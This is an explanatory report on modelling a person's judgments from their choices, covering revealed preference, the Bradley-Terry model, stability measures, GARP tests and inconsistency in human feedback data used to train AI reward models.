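# Learning a person's judgments from their choices, and whether a model should copy their inconsistencies

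## What it means to learn a person's judgments from their choices

A model of a person's judgments is a formula or AI system built from a record of that person's past decisions to predict or reproduce what they would decide in new cases. The record might include a doctor's choices between patients, a manager's cost estimates, or a user's choices between a chatbot's answers. Psychologists studying how steady expert judgment is, economists inferring preferences from purchases, and computer scientists training AI systems on human feedback have all encountered people who contradict themselves.

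In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen asked seven experienced software consultants to estimate, from written descriptions, how many hours programming tasks would take. The consultants estimated a few of the tasks twice, at least a month apart. One consultant estimated 80 hours for a task the first time and 30 hours the second, from the same description. What should a model trained on both estimates return when the task comes up a third time? It could return 80, the more recent estimate of 30, the midpoint of 55, or a range that includes both estimates. It could also return no estimate and ask the consultant.

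A choice between two options has no midpoint. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, and repeatedly showed them some of the same pairs over two weeks. In one pair, Patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependent and had waited seven, but was expected to be able to work more hours afterwards. Someone who picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday has given a model two training examples that cancel out. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study of the same kind and asked whether an AI system should follow the earlier answer, the later one, their average or neither. They say it depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from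 the person adopting new values, which the two answers alone do not show.

### Reading preferences off choices

Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could infer what people want from what they buy, an approach now called revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals that they prefer the first. With enough purchases, economists can rank the shopper's preferences and use the ranking to predict choices nobody has observed. For example, a shopper who chooses X over Y and Y over Z should choose X over Z. The approach is attractive for modelling a person because it requires only a record of their choices and no introspection from them.

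Revealed preference also requires the choices to fit a ranking. A person who chose A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday has revealed both preferences, and no ranking can contain both. In this report, a person's choices are inconsistent if no single fixed ranking of the options could produce them all. Applied strictly, revealed preference can only identify such choices as inconsistent.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that each item has a fixed place on a person's inner scale, but that the sensation it produces varies around that place from one encounter to the next. When choosing between two items, the person compares the sensations they produce at that moment and reports which is stronger. People therefore almost always put items that are far apart on the scale in the same order, but often reverse the order of items that are close together. How often someone switches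 between A and B indicates how close the two are for them, which is the main reason people who build models of human judgment do not simply throw contradictory answers away.

Economists later took up the idea that choice is partly random. Strzalecki, in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, points to growing evidence that economic choices vary in this way, with a substantial share of reversals whether the trials are days or only minutes apart. "Random" here describes the pattern in the data, not its cause. When Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people the same question several times in a row, almost all of those who varied their answers reported doing so, and 79% said they had done it on purpose, typically to hedge. A record of choices alone doesn't show whether someone was hedging or had a lapse of attention.

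### The Bradley-Terry formula

A choice model is a formula that turns the estimated values of options into probabilities of choosing each. The one that dominates this field is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every option a score, written u, and sets the probability of choosing A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability of choosing A is one half. As A's score rises above B's, the probability approaches one but never reaches it, so someone who strongly prefers A may still choose B. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and in 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options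 are available. Thurstone's version uses the normal curve instead of the logistic curve, and the fitted results are usually very similar.

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) reprints a small example from the 1952 paper. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, and each taster judged every pair of diets five times. One taster chose diet 1 in seven of its ten comparisons, diet 2 in five and diet 3 in three. The scores that best fit these choices are −0.63, −1.21 and −1.78. Diet 1's score is 1.15 higher than diet 3's, which the formula converts to a 76% chance of choosing diet 1 over diet 3. So under the model, this taster would choose diet 3 over diet 1 about one time in four, even with no change in taste.

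With the same scores, if the taster judges each of the three pairs once, the chance of a circle (1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1) is about 10%, and so is the chance of the opposite circle. Hamilton and colleagues show that the two directions are always equally likely under the Bradley-Terry model. One circle in a person's record is therefore weak evidence that their preferences really are circular. Repeated circles in the same direction are stronger evidence, because the model cannot represent a tendency to favor one direction.

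The other taster disliked diet 1 and chose it once in ten comparisons. For this person, the chance of preferring diet 1 to diet 3 is 10%. Pooling the two tasters' records gives a figure of 43%, which is wrong for both of them. Bradley tested for disagreement between the tasters and found that it accounted for most of the apparent effect of diet. The data set is tiny, but it shows why a model of one person has to start from that person's choices.

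Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding five to every score leaves them unchanged. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) therefore fixes the scores by requiring them to sum to zero. A score of 2 has no meaning by itself, and an item with that score is not "twice as good" as one with a score of 1.

The tasters' scores cover only three diets. To predict judgments about new cases, a modeller describes each option by its features and fits a weight to each feature. Keswani and colleagues did this separately for every participant. A patient's score was the weighted sum of features such as years of life gained, number of child dependents and years on the waiting list. Suppose someone's weights were 0.5 per dependent and 0.1 per year of life gained (invented numbers). A patient with two more dependents than another but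 ten fewer years to gain would have the same score, and the model would give each patient even odds of being chosen. The same weights can be applied to patients the person has never seen.

### The forms that inconsistency takes

Contradictions in a personal record come in several forms, and a record can hold all of them at once.

- A person gives different answers to a repeated question, like the consultant with the 80 and the 30 hours.
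- Preferences run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.
- The answer moves with the wording or the order of the options. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the classic finding that people choose differently when a "90% survival rate" becomes a "10% mortality rate".
- The person changes over time, for example by coming to rely on fewer features of a case than before.
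- A stated rule conflicts with a decided case. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe someone who wants an automated rule to save as many people as possible, and also wants it to save close family, and who then faces a choice between a thousand strangers and their own mother.

The Bradley-Terry model handles only the first of these well. It gives each option a single score that does not change over time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the single score and the absence of circular preferences among the model's assumptions, and warns that real preference data often violate such assumptions. When a person's choices violate them, the fitting procedure still returns scores and treats whatever the scores cannot explain as chance.

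### Noise and bias

Noise and bias need to be distinguished because averaging a person's answers removes only the noise. Noise is the part of an answer that changes between occasions although nothing relevant has changed, while bias is a deviation that recurs in the same direction. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes bias as the average error and noise as the variability of error. Most of the interview concerns noise between people, such as two judges who pass different sentences for the same crime, but Kahneman adds that noise also occurs within one person who meets the same problem twice without recognising it.

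Character Lab's *Noise*, an excerpt from the book that Kahneman wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, illustrates bias and noise with an exercise in which the reader tries to time five laps of exactly ten seconds on a phone's stopwatch without looking at it. Suppose the laps come out at 9.1, 9.5, 9.3, 9.9 and 9.2 seconds. Their mean is 9.4, so the bias is −0.6 seconds. The noise is the scatter around 9.4, which has a standard deviation of about 0.28. *Precision in the Face of Noise* gives the rule that the mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, which here is 0.36 plus 0.08, or 0.44. Averaging a thousand laps by the same person would shrink the 0.08 to almost nothing but leave the 0.36 unchanged.

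A model fitted to many of one person's decisions does something like this averaging. It can remove much of the noise, but it also learns any bias that runs through the whole record.

The stopwatch is an easy case because the correct time is known. Someone can also check the consultant's estimates by doing the work and counting the hours. Nobody can look up the right recipient of a kidney, so a modeller can detect a bias there only where the person's choices depend on something that plainly should not matter. For example, a modeller can find a bias towards whichever patient appears on the left by swapping the patients' positions, without needing a theory of justice. Both kidney studies shuffled the positions for every repeat.

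The condition "nothing relevant has changed" in the definition of noise also requires someone to decide what is relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of settings may have a real but weak preference for A, as a random choice model would imply. They object that such a model treats a person with no opinion at all, or one whose answers follow the order of presentation, in the same way. Flanigan and Si make a related point about indecision. Someone torn between a parent and a crowd, and someone who does not care whether a trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag, may both split their answers evenly, and the Bradley-Terry model gives both of them a score difference of zero.

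### What people want such models for

How much any of this matters depends on the use. Four come up repeatedly, and the consultant's two estimates look different under each.

Someone may want to predict what the person will say. A project manager who needs to know what figure the consultant will write down next week has to account for how much the consultant's estimates vary, and the right prediction may be a range from 30 to 80 hours. Someone else may want answers in the person's place while they are away or busy. A recent way to get them is to use a stand-in, often called a digital twin, which is a language model given one person's records and asked to answer as that person. A firm may want to apply the consultant's expertise to hundreds of new tasks, in which case it wants to reproduce how they weigh up a job, without the effects of their mood on a particular afternoon. Finally, a developer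 may want to train an assistant on the person's feedback, so that it writes code or drafts letters the way they like.

The forecaster and the firm start from the same record, but the forecaster has reason to copy the person, which means building a model whose answers vary and err as the person's do. The firm has reason to smooth, which means building a model that applies the person's estimated policy the same way every time.

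Training an assistant usually involves a reward model, a neural network that scores the assistant's responses. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer trains the network so that the Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from its scores match those picks as closely as possible. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to make high-scoring responses more likely.

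*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this procedure's central formula is the binary logit, which economists have long used to estimate preferences from choices. Using the same formula does not mean that the scores measure what anyone values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the formula a local approximation and recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons held back from training.

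Most reward models pool comparisons from many people. According to the economics survey, the result depends on whom the developer sampled and how the training combined their comparisons, so it isn't a neutral "human preference". The two pork tasters had the same problem. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) instead fits a separate Bradley-Terry reward model to each user's comparisons. This keeps disagreements between users out of the scores, but not each user's own inconsistencies.

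## Measuring how often a person contradicts themselves

The most direct way to measure inconsistency is to ask a person the same questions more than once and compare the answers. Someone who recognises a question may repeat their earlier answer, so researchers hide the repeats among many other questions, change their layout, and usually leave some time before asking again. The same check works on the comparisons people make to train AI systems.

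Boerstler and colleagues ran this test twice with the kidney choices. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and asked them to complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second, so someone who finished the second study judged each of the six pairs 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients' sides and also shuffled the order of the features on the screen. Most of the other pairs combined features at random. Two pairs per session were attention checks, in which one patient would lose years of life by getting the kidney.

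In the second study, participants saw a window after every choice where they could confirm it or go back. On the repeated pairs, they went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so accidental clicks probably explain few of the reversals.

### Stability and retest agreement

Boerstler and colleagues measured the stability of people's answers, meaning how often a person gives their more common answer when the same question is repeated. Someone who picks Patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. Stability can't fall below 50%, because the more common of two answers always makes up at least half the total.

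Retest agreement is the probability that two answers by the same person to the same question match. If someone picks A with probability p each time, independently, then both answers are A with probability p² and both are B with probability (1 − p)². So

retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.8, the chance that the two answers match is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. A person with 80% stability therefore contradicts themselves on about a third of retests.

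To estimate retest agreement from a record, count the pairs of answers that match. Ten answers form 45 pairs. If eight answers are A and two are B, 28 pairs match on A and one matches on B, which gives 29 out of 45, or 64%. (Putting the observed 80% straight into the formula gives a slightly higher number because it also counts each answer as matching itself.)

Stability flatters people, especially when there are few repeats. Suppose someone decides by tossing a fair coin. Their true probability of choosing A is 50%, but ten tosses rarely split exactly five and five, and stability always counts whichever side came up more. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 equally likely sequences:

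| Split | Sequences | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–5 | 252 | 50% |
| 6–4 | 420 | 60% |
| 7–3 | 240 | 70% |
| 8–2 | 90 | 80% |
| 9–1 | 20 | 90% |
| 10–0 | 2 | 100% |

Stability is the share of a person's repeated answers to a question that match their most common answer. Someone who chose between two answers by tossing a fair coin would have an average stability of 75% over two tosses, 62% over ten and 59% over 20, so the measure depends on how many times the question is asked. Retest agreement is the share of pairs of answers that match, and it averages 50% for the coin tosser however many tosses there are.

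The inflation matters most for people who are close to indifferent. Someone who picks A 60% of the time has an average stability of 65% over ten repeats, barely above the coin tosser's 62%. For someone who picks A 80% of the time, the average is 80.1%, so there is almost no inflation.

### What the kidney studies found

Boerstler and colleagues analysed only participants who gave at least 300 of the 600 requested answers, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. They also dropped any session in which a participant failed an attention check. People who answer hundreds of kidney questions and pass the checks are probably more careful than most, so the results may understate how often people in general reverse themselves.

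The researchers had designed three of the six repeated pairs to be uncontroversial and three to divide people. In the second study the results were:

| Repeated pair | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
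| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the first study, only one of the three pairs meant to be controversial divided people, with a 59–41 split. That pair's stability was 90%.

Participants varied widely around these averages. Only five of the 52 participants in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. On each controversial pair, eight or nine participants had a stability below 70%, which is about what someone answering by coin toss would often score. Given this spread, retest agreement on the controversial pairs works out at roughly 80%, so a participant who judged one of these pairs twice would contradict themselves about one time in five.

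The larger study by Keswani and colleagues gave similar results. It started with 1,410 participants and analyzed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. Depending on the pair, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. Each person saw a repeated pair only six to ten times. Over that many repeats, someone answering at random would depart from their most frequent answer 34% to 38% of the time, rather than 50%, so a rate of 20% is less consistent than it sounds.

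### Which choices people reverse

Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people reverse themselves because they rush. Discarding fast answers did not improve stability. In the second study, stability was 93.1% for all repeated pairs and 92.1% for answers that took at least nine seconds. On the controversial pairs, participants spent longer on answers that went against their usual choice. For the second controversial pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

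The number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain much of the variation in stability either. One uncontroversial pair differed on five features, as all three controversial pairs did, but its stability was 99%.

The best predictor of stability was how close the choice was for that person. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial pairs, people with larger gaps were more stable (a correlation of 0.43). This fits Thurstone's account of close choices.

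This is partly circular because the fitted data included the repeated pairs, so someone who keeps switching on a pair pushes their own estimated gap between the two options towards zero. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating each person's weights only from the unrepeated pairs, and still found that people were less stable on closer choices. In their data, people who used more features or took longer to answer were also less stable.

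Boerstler and colleagues point out that close choices are the most informative about where a person draws the line between two options, but a single answer is least reliable on those same choices. This makes it harder to build a model of the person's judgments.

### Models fitted to separate sessions

Six repeated pairs are a small sample of a person's judgments, so Boerstler and colleagues also used the other answers. They trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session, had the models predict a choice for every possible pair of patients (5.76 million in the second study), and counted how often two models agreed.

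In the second study, models trained on different sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. By this measure, participants were only slightly more similar to themselves in another session than to other participants.

Some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to just 60 answers. To find out how much, the researchers invented a decision-maker who followed a fixed list of rules without error, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer or, if the waits were equal, to whoever had more dependents. This decision-maker's session models agreed on only 89% of pairs, so around 11 of the 20 points of disagreement within a person would have appeared even with perfectly consistent answers.

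Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people changed how they decided from session to session, but the gap could also be noise.

If a participant kept one policy but applied it slightly inconsistently, their session models would also agree less than those of someone who followed a rule without error. Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of real change. Their session models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a rank correlation of −0.12), and a constant level of noise would not produce that trend.

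### Counting circular triples

Most existing records contain no deliberately repeated questions, but a modeller can still check whether the choices are consistent with each other. One way is to count circular triples, in which the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

If someone has compared every pair of options once, we can count the circular triples from each option's number of wins, without checking every triple. In any triple that is not circular, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples. The number of circular triples is the total number of triples minus the sum of these counts over all options. For example, suppose five options have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Their counts are 6, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so 8 triples are not circular. Five options form 10 triples, so the other two are circular.

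*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) converts this count into Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, which is one minus the number of circles divided by the largest number possible. Five options allow at most five circles, so the coefficient here is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. This measure also makes people look more consistent than they are. Someone choosing at random makes a quarter of all triples circular on average, which gives an average coefficient of 0.5 with five options and 0.25 with ten.

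The person doesn't need to have compared every pair. If the compared pairs are a random sample, the share of circles among the complete triples is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples. But complete triples are rare in sparse records. Someone who has compared a random tenth of the pairs among 50 options has made about 120 comparisons, which contain only about 20 complete triples.

Counting circles and repeating questions catch different problems. Someone who picks a ranking at random each morning and follows it all day never produces a circle within a day, but repeating the questions on another day reveals the inconsistency. Someone who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A gives the same answers every time, so only counting circles reveals the problem. When Pokharel and colleagues asked three language models to prioritise homeless households and emergency patients, Llama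 produced the fewest circles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run. Neither check detects a bias that a judge applies consistently.

A single circle may also arise by chance, as with the pork taster. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) developed tests for preferences that really are circular. The tests use comparisons that record how strongly one option beat another, and check whether a single set of scores can reproduce the average margins. In simulations, they detected real circles much more often than the classical test based on counting circles. They can't detect anything if the compared pairs form no closed loop.

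### Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index

Economists have a test for whether choices made within a budget contradict each other. Suppose a shopper has $20 a week for coffee and tea. In week 1, coffee costs $2 and tea costs $1, and she buys 7 coffees and 6 teas. In week 2, coffee costs $1 and tea costs $2, and she buys 4 coffees and 8 teas. She spends the full $20 both times.

At week 1's prices, the week 2 basket would have cost $16. She could have bought it and had $4 left for more drinks, so she has revealed a strict preference for the week 1 basket. But at week 2's prices, the week 1 basket would have cost $19, so she has also revealed a strict preference for the week 2 basket. No single ranking in which more is better is consistent with both purchases.

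The general rule is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen basket over any basket that cost no more, and a strict preference over any that cost less. A person violates GARP when their revealed preferences form a chain that returns to its starting point and includes at least one strict preference.

A shopper who maximises a fixed utility function satisfies GARP. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, shows that, conversely, if a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP, then there is a continuous, concave, strictly increasing utility function under which each purchase was the best the shopper could afford (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the theorem doesn't require the modeller to choose a formula for the shopper's preferences. It does require that the shopper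 prefers more to less. Without this requirement, a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could buy anything, and no purchase could contradict any other.

The theorem also turns the test into arithmetic. The purchases pass if there is a utility number u for each purchase and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for every two purchases s and t,

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at t's prices − cost of basket t at t's prices)

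For the coffee drinker, this requires u(2) ≤ u(1) − 4λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − λ(2). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −4λ(1) − λ(2), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Real shoppers often fail the test, so economists also measure how badly they fail. The usual measure, the critical cost efficiency index, relaxes the test by counting a purchase as revealing a preference only over baskets that cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the contradictions disappear. The coffee drinker's two contradictory preferences involve baskets costing 80% and 95% of her budget. Lowering e just below 0.95 removes the second preference, and with it the contradiction, so her index is 0.95. Her purchases fit someone who maximises a utility function but may overlook improvements worth up to 5% of the budget.

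*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a small flaw in the index, which can equal 1 even when GARP fails. If the week 1 basket had cost exactly $20 in week 2, any reduction in e, however small, would have removed the contradiction. It is therefore worth reporting both the index and whether the purchases pass GARP.

### How much a pass means

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) applied GARP to moral judgments. They asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war when bombing civilians would save a larger number of soldiers. Across 21 scenarios, they varied how many soldiers each civilian death would save, which works like a price. Each person judged all the scenarios under two descriptions of the war, which differed in whether the civilians or the soldiers were willing participants.

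Depending on the description, 71% to 78% of participants never violated GARP, while simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 violations. This test measures something different from the kidney studies, where hardly anyone was perfectly stable, because a person's answers can vary without forming a forbidden chain. When Guzmán and colleagues took perfectly consistent sets of answers and changed one answer at random, about 38% of the sets still passed. Also, 367 participants chose the same extreme every time, such as never sacrificing a civilian, which can't violate GARP. Among participants who made compromise judgments, 58% to 64% had no violations.

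The test is even weaker when there are more goods to choose among. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) give an example with two budgets and two goods in which 82% of all possible choices satisfy GARP. Adding a third good raises this to 95%. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share that pass approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A short record of choices among many goods will therefore pass almost regardless of how the person chose.

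A score should therefore be compared with the scores that random choices produce on the same budgets. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, 25,000 simulated subjects who chose at random had an average efficiency index of 0.60, so a real participant's 0.95 in that experiment would be informative. The coffee drinker's 0.95 is weak evidence about her because it comes from only two purchases.

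Even with a good benchmark, a single test session doesn't show how consistent a person generally is. Nitsch et al. (2022) found that individual scores on consistency tests had low reliability, and replicated this in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total.

### How many repeats are worth paying for

If a researcher can still question the person, repeating questions is a more direct way to measure how often they contradict themselves. The number of repeats needed depends on what the researcher wants to know.

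For one important pair, asking ten times can reveal a strong preference, because a fair coin lands the same way nine or more times out of ten only about 2% of the time. Weak preferences take far more repeats to detect. Reliably distinguishing a person who picks A 60% of the time from someone choosing by coin toss takes about 200 repeats, and nobody is likely to sit through that many.

A researcher who wants to know how often someone contradicts themselves overall should usually ask many questions twice rather than a few questions many times, because people are much steadier on some questions than on others. If a person's retest agreement is 80%, asking 50 questions twice will estimate it to within about 11 percentage points, and asking 200 twice to within about 5.5. With only two answers per question, the researcher should report retest agreement rather than stability, which would average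 75% even for someone who answered by tossing a coin.

Repeating easy questions mostly confirms what the first answer already showed. Boerstler and colleagues consider a single session adequate where people have clear preferences or where 80% to 90% stability is good enough, and recommend repeats for difficult questions with serious consequences. If a researcher repeats only difficult questions, the result describes those questions and not the whole record. The overall stability of 93% in the second kidney study depends on the researchers' choice to make half of the repeated pairs easy.

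Repeating questions can also change how people answer them. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) asked 308 people to choose between money lotteries from the same 15 menus five times, without feedback. By the last round, 57.5% of participants made choices that all fit a single strict ranking of their own, nearly twice as many as in the first round. Many repeats may therefore lead a researcher to underestimate how inconsistent people were in their original decisions, which is another reason to ask many questions twice rather than a few questions twenty times.

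## Finding out what a contradiction means

Repeating questions shows how often a person contradicts themselves but not why, and a modeller needs to know why before deciding how to treat the contradictions. At least seven things could explain why the software consultant estimated 80 hours for a task and later estimated 30.

| Explanation | What could have happened | What to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
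| A slip | The consultant skipped a paragraph of the description. | One odd answer among many steady ones, which the person corrects when they see it again |
| No opinion | The consultant had no idea, and wrote a number because the form required one. | Answers that scatter widely and don't fit the person's other answers |
| An opinion formed on the spot | The database work came to mind the first time and the user interface the second. | Answers that move with the wording, the order or whatever the person was just thinking about |
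| A badly put question | The description did not say whether to count testing. | The person explains the two answers by two readings of the question |
| A change of mind | The consultant learned a faster method in between. | Early answers that agree with each other, late answers that agree with each other, and a similar shift in related cases |
| A missing consideration | The consultant knew the second time that a colleague had written half the code. | The contradiction disappears once someone adds the missing fact to the record |
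| A conflict between values | The consultant wanted to be cautious and also wanted to win the work. | Slow answers, going back and forth, or discomfort about having to choose |

Two answers are rarely enough to decide between these explanations, but with more answers, their order helps. Suppose someone has judged the same pair of options ten times and picked each option five times. Their stability is 50% whatever the order. But if the first five answers were all A and the last five all B, the person probably changed their mind. Only two of the 252 possible orders of five As and five Bs have a single switch. Strictly alternating answers are equally rare, and they suggest that the person is giving each option a turn. Short records can't show this, because with two As and two Bs, a single switch turns up by chance a third of the time.

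A real change of mind should also change the person's answers to related questions. If the consultant has found a faster way to build web forms, their estimates should drop for every task that involves web forms. If only one estimate drops, it is more likely to be a slip.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. He concluded that many of them had no stable attitude. Survey researchers call answers given without a stable attitude non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to the training of AI systems and list some of its later findings. People without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option greatly changes the distribution of answers. Non-attitudes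 also fail to predict what people do.

Other people have relevant considerations in mind but no settled opinion. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. In a 1971 experiment, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people would choose gamble A over gamble B but assign a higher number to B. A record that mixes choices and ratings can therefore contradict itself even if the person is consistent within each format.

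According to the political scientist John Zaller, people's answers vary because they hold a mixture of considerations about a topic and answer from the ones that happen to come to mind. Suppose someone has seven considerations in favour of a policy and three against (invented numbers). If they answer from the first one they think of, they say yes 70% of the time. If they think of three and go with the majority, they say yes 82% of the time. Their varying answers are still evidence of which way they lean, unlike the answers of someone with no opinion.

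Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks to separate such cases. They ask the same question again, reword it, change the order of the options, and compare answers to different questions about the same value. In their scheme, an answer that changes when the question is repeated suggests a non-attitude, one that changes with the wording suggests a constructed preference, and one that changes with the order of the options suggests that the person is answering with little effort. Inconsistent answers across different questions could mean either that the person has no position or that their position is still unsettled.

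Asking a question twice is a weaker test for non-attitudes than the proposal implies. It treats people as probably having no attitude if, on questions with two options, they match their own earlier answers about half the time. But someone who picks A 60% of the time would match their earlier answers only 52% of the time, and someone who cares intensely about both options can also be close to 50%.

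Rewording a question also needs care, because both versions must mean the same thing. "Is this response helpful?" can be reworded as "Does this response assist the user effectively?" But changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds a criterion, so a person can reasonably answer the two questions differently.

None of the four checks catches a vaguely worded question if the person always reads it the same way, because vague wording only produces a contradiction when one person switches between readings. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third offering advice they can act on. Each may answer consistently, but a model will learn something different from each of them. To find out how someone reads a question, a researcher usually has to ask them.

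### Contradictions in two feedback datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets of human judgments about AI. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants scored the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each score as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100.

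Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find comparable items. The model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person's scores for them were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

The PluriHarms figure is less reliable than it looks. Nobody in that dataset rated the same request twice, so the researchers had to accept looser matches, with a similarity of 0.7 instead of the 0.9 they required in PRISM. Only seven pairs of requests qualified, and up to 100 people judged each pair, giving 673 comparisons. The researchers thought that the requests in four of the seven pairs differed in harm. In one of these pairs, the first request is about how a school records and shares grades,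 and the second is about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Their average ratings were 28 and 51. Someone who rates the second request higher isn't contradicting themselves, but the count includes them. Based on the breakdown in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction the researchers expected.

The three pairs that they judged equally harmful are better evidence. On those, 29% of comparisons were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 apart. In the most extreme case, one participant rated two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. The average ratings for the two wordings were 80 and 65, so people in general were biased toward rating the first as more harmful.

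The two wordings of a question about finding security flaws in software had nearly equal average ratings, 48 and 49, yet 22% of participants rated them more than 30 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to wording, and so classify them as preferences formed on the spot. But the same people's ratings might have differed by 30 points even if the wording had been identical. Separating the effect of wording from this ordinary variation requires knowing how much each person's ratings vary on an exact repeat, which PluriHarms can't show. In a small follow-up survey with reworded questions, two of the 15 participants changed a score by 15 points or more.

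The problem with PRISM is that the paper reports two very different inconsistency rates at the same similarity threshold. The main analysis gives 20% from 683 pairs, while a robustness check in the appendix gives 55% from 43,933. Participants scored up to four different responses to each opening message. If the robustness check matched pairs by the message alone, it would count a participant as inconsistent for scoring a good response higher than a bad one. The paper also reports that the typical participant was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs. That is close to the robustness check's 55%, so it may have the same flaw.

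### Forty-four repeats

The strictest evidence in PRISM comes from cases where the message, the response and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such cases in which one person's scores differed by 15 points or more. The average difference was 35 points. They read each case and assigned it to a category:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No opinion | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
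| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | A response that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

The greeting in the first row is short and suitable, so nobody has grounds for a strong opinion about it, and scores that span the whole scale can't reflect one. But a person could fairly call the answer about Kanye West balanced or evasive, and may have judged it balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

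These percentages apply only to large contradictions. The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 25 cases in the first row don't mean that 57% of all feedback has no opinion behind it.

The categories also depend on interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues assigned them partly by judging what kind of content each case involved and whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about it. They classified as non-attitudes all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, seven of the eight about factual questions, and none of the other 18. A strong association between content and category was likely from the start because they had used content to assign the categories, though they see the pattern as evidence that the categories capture something real. They acknowledge that someone with no opinion and someone with a very unstable one can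 produce identical scores, and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

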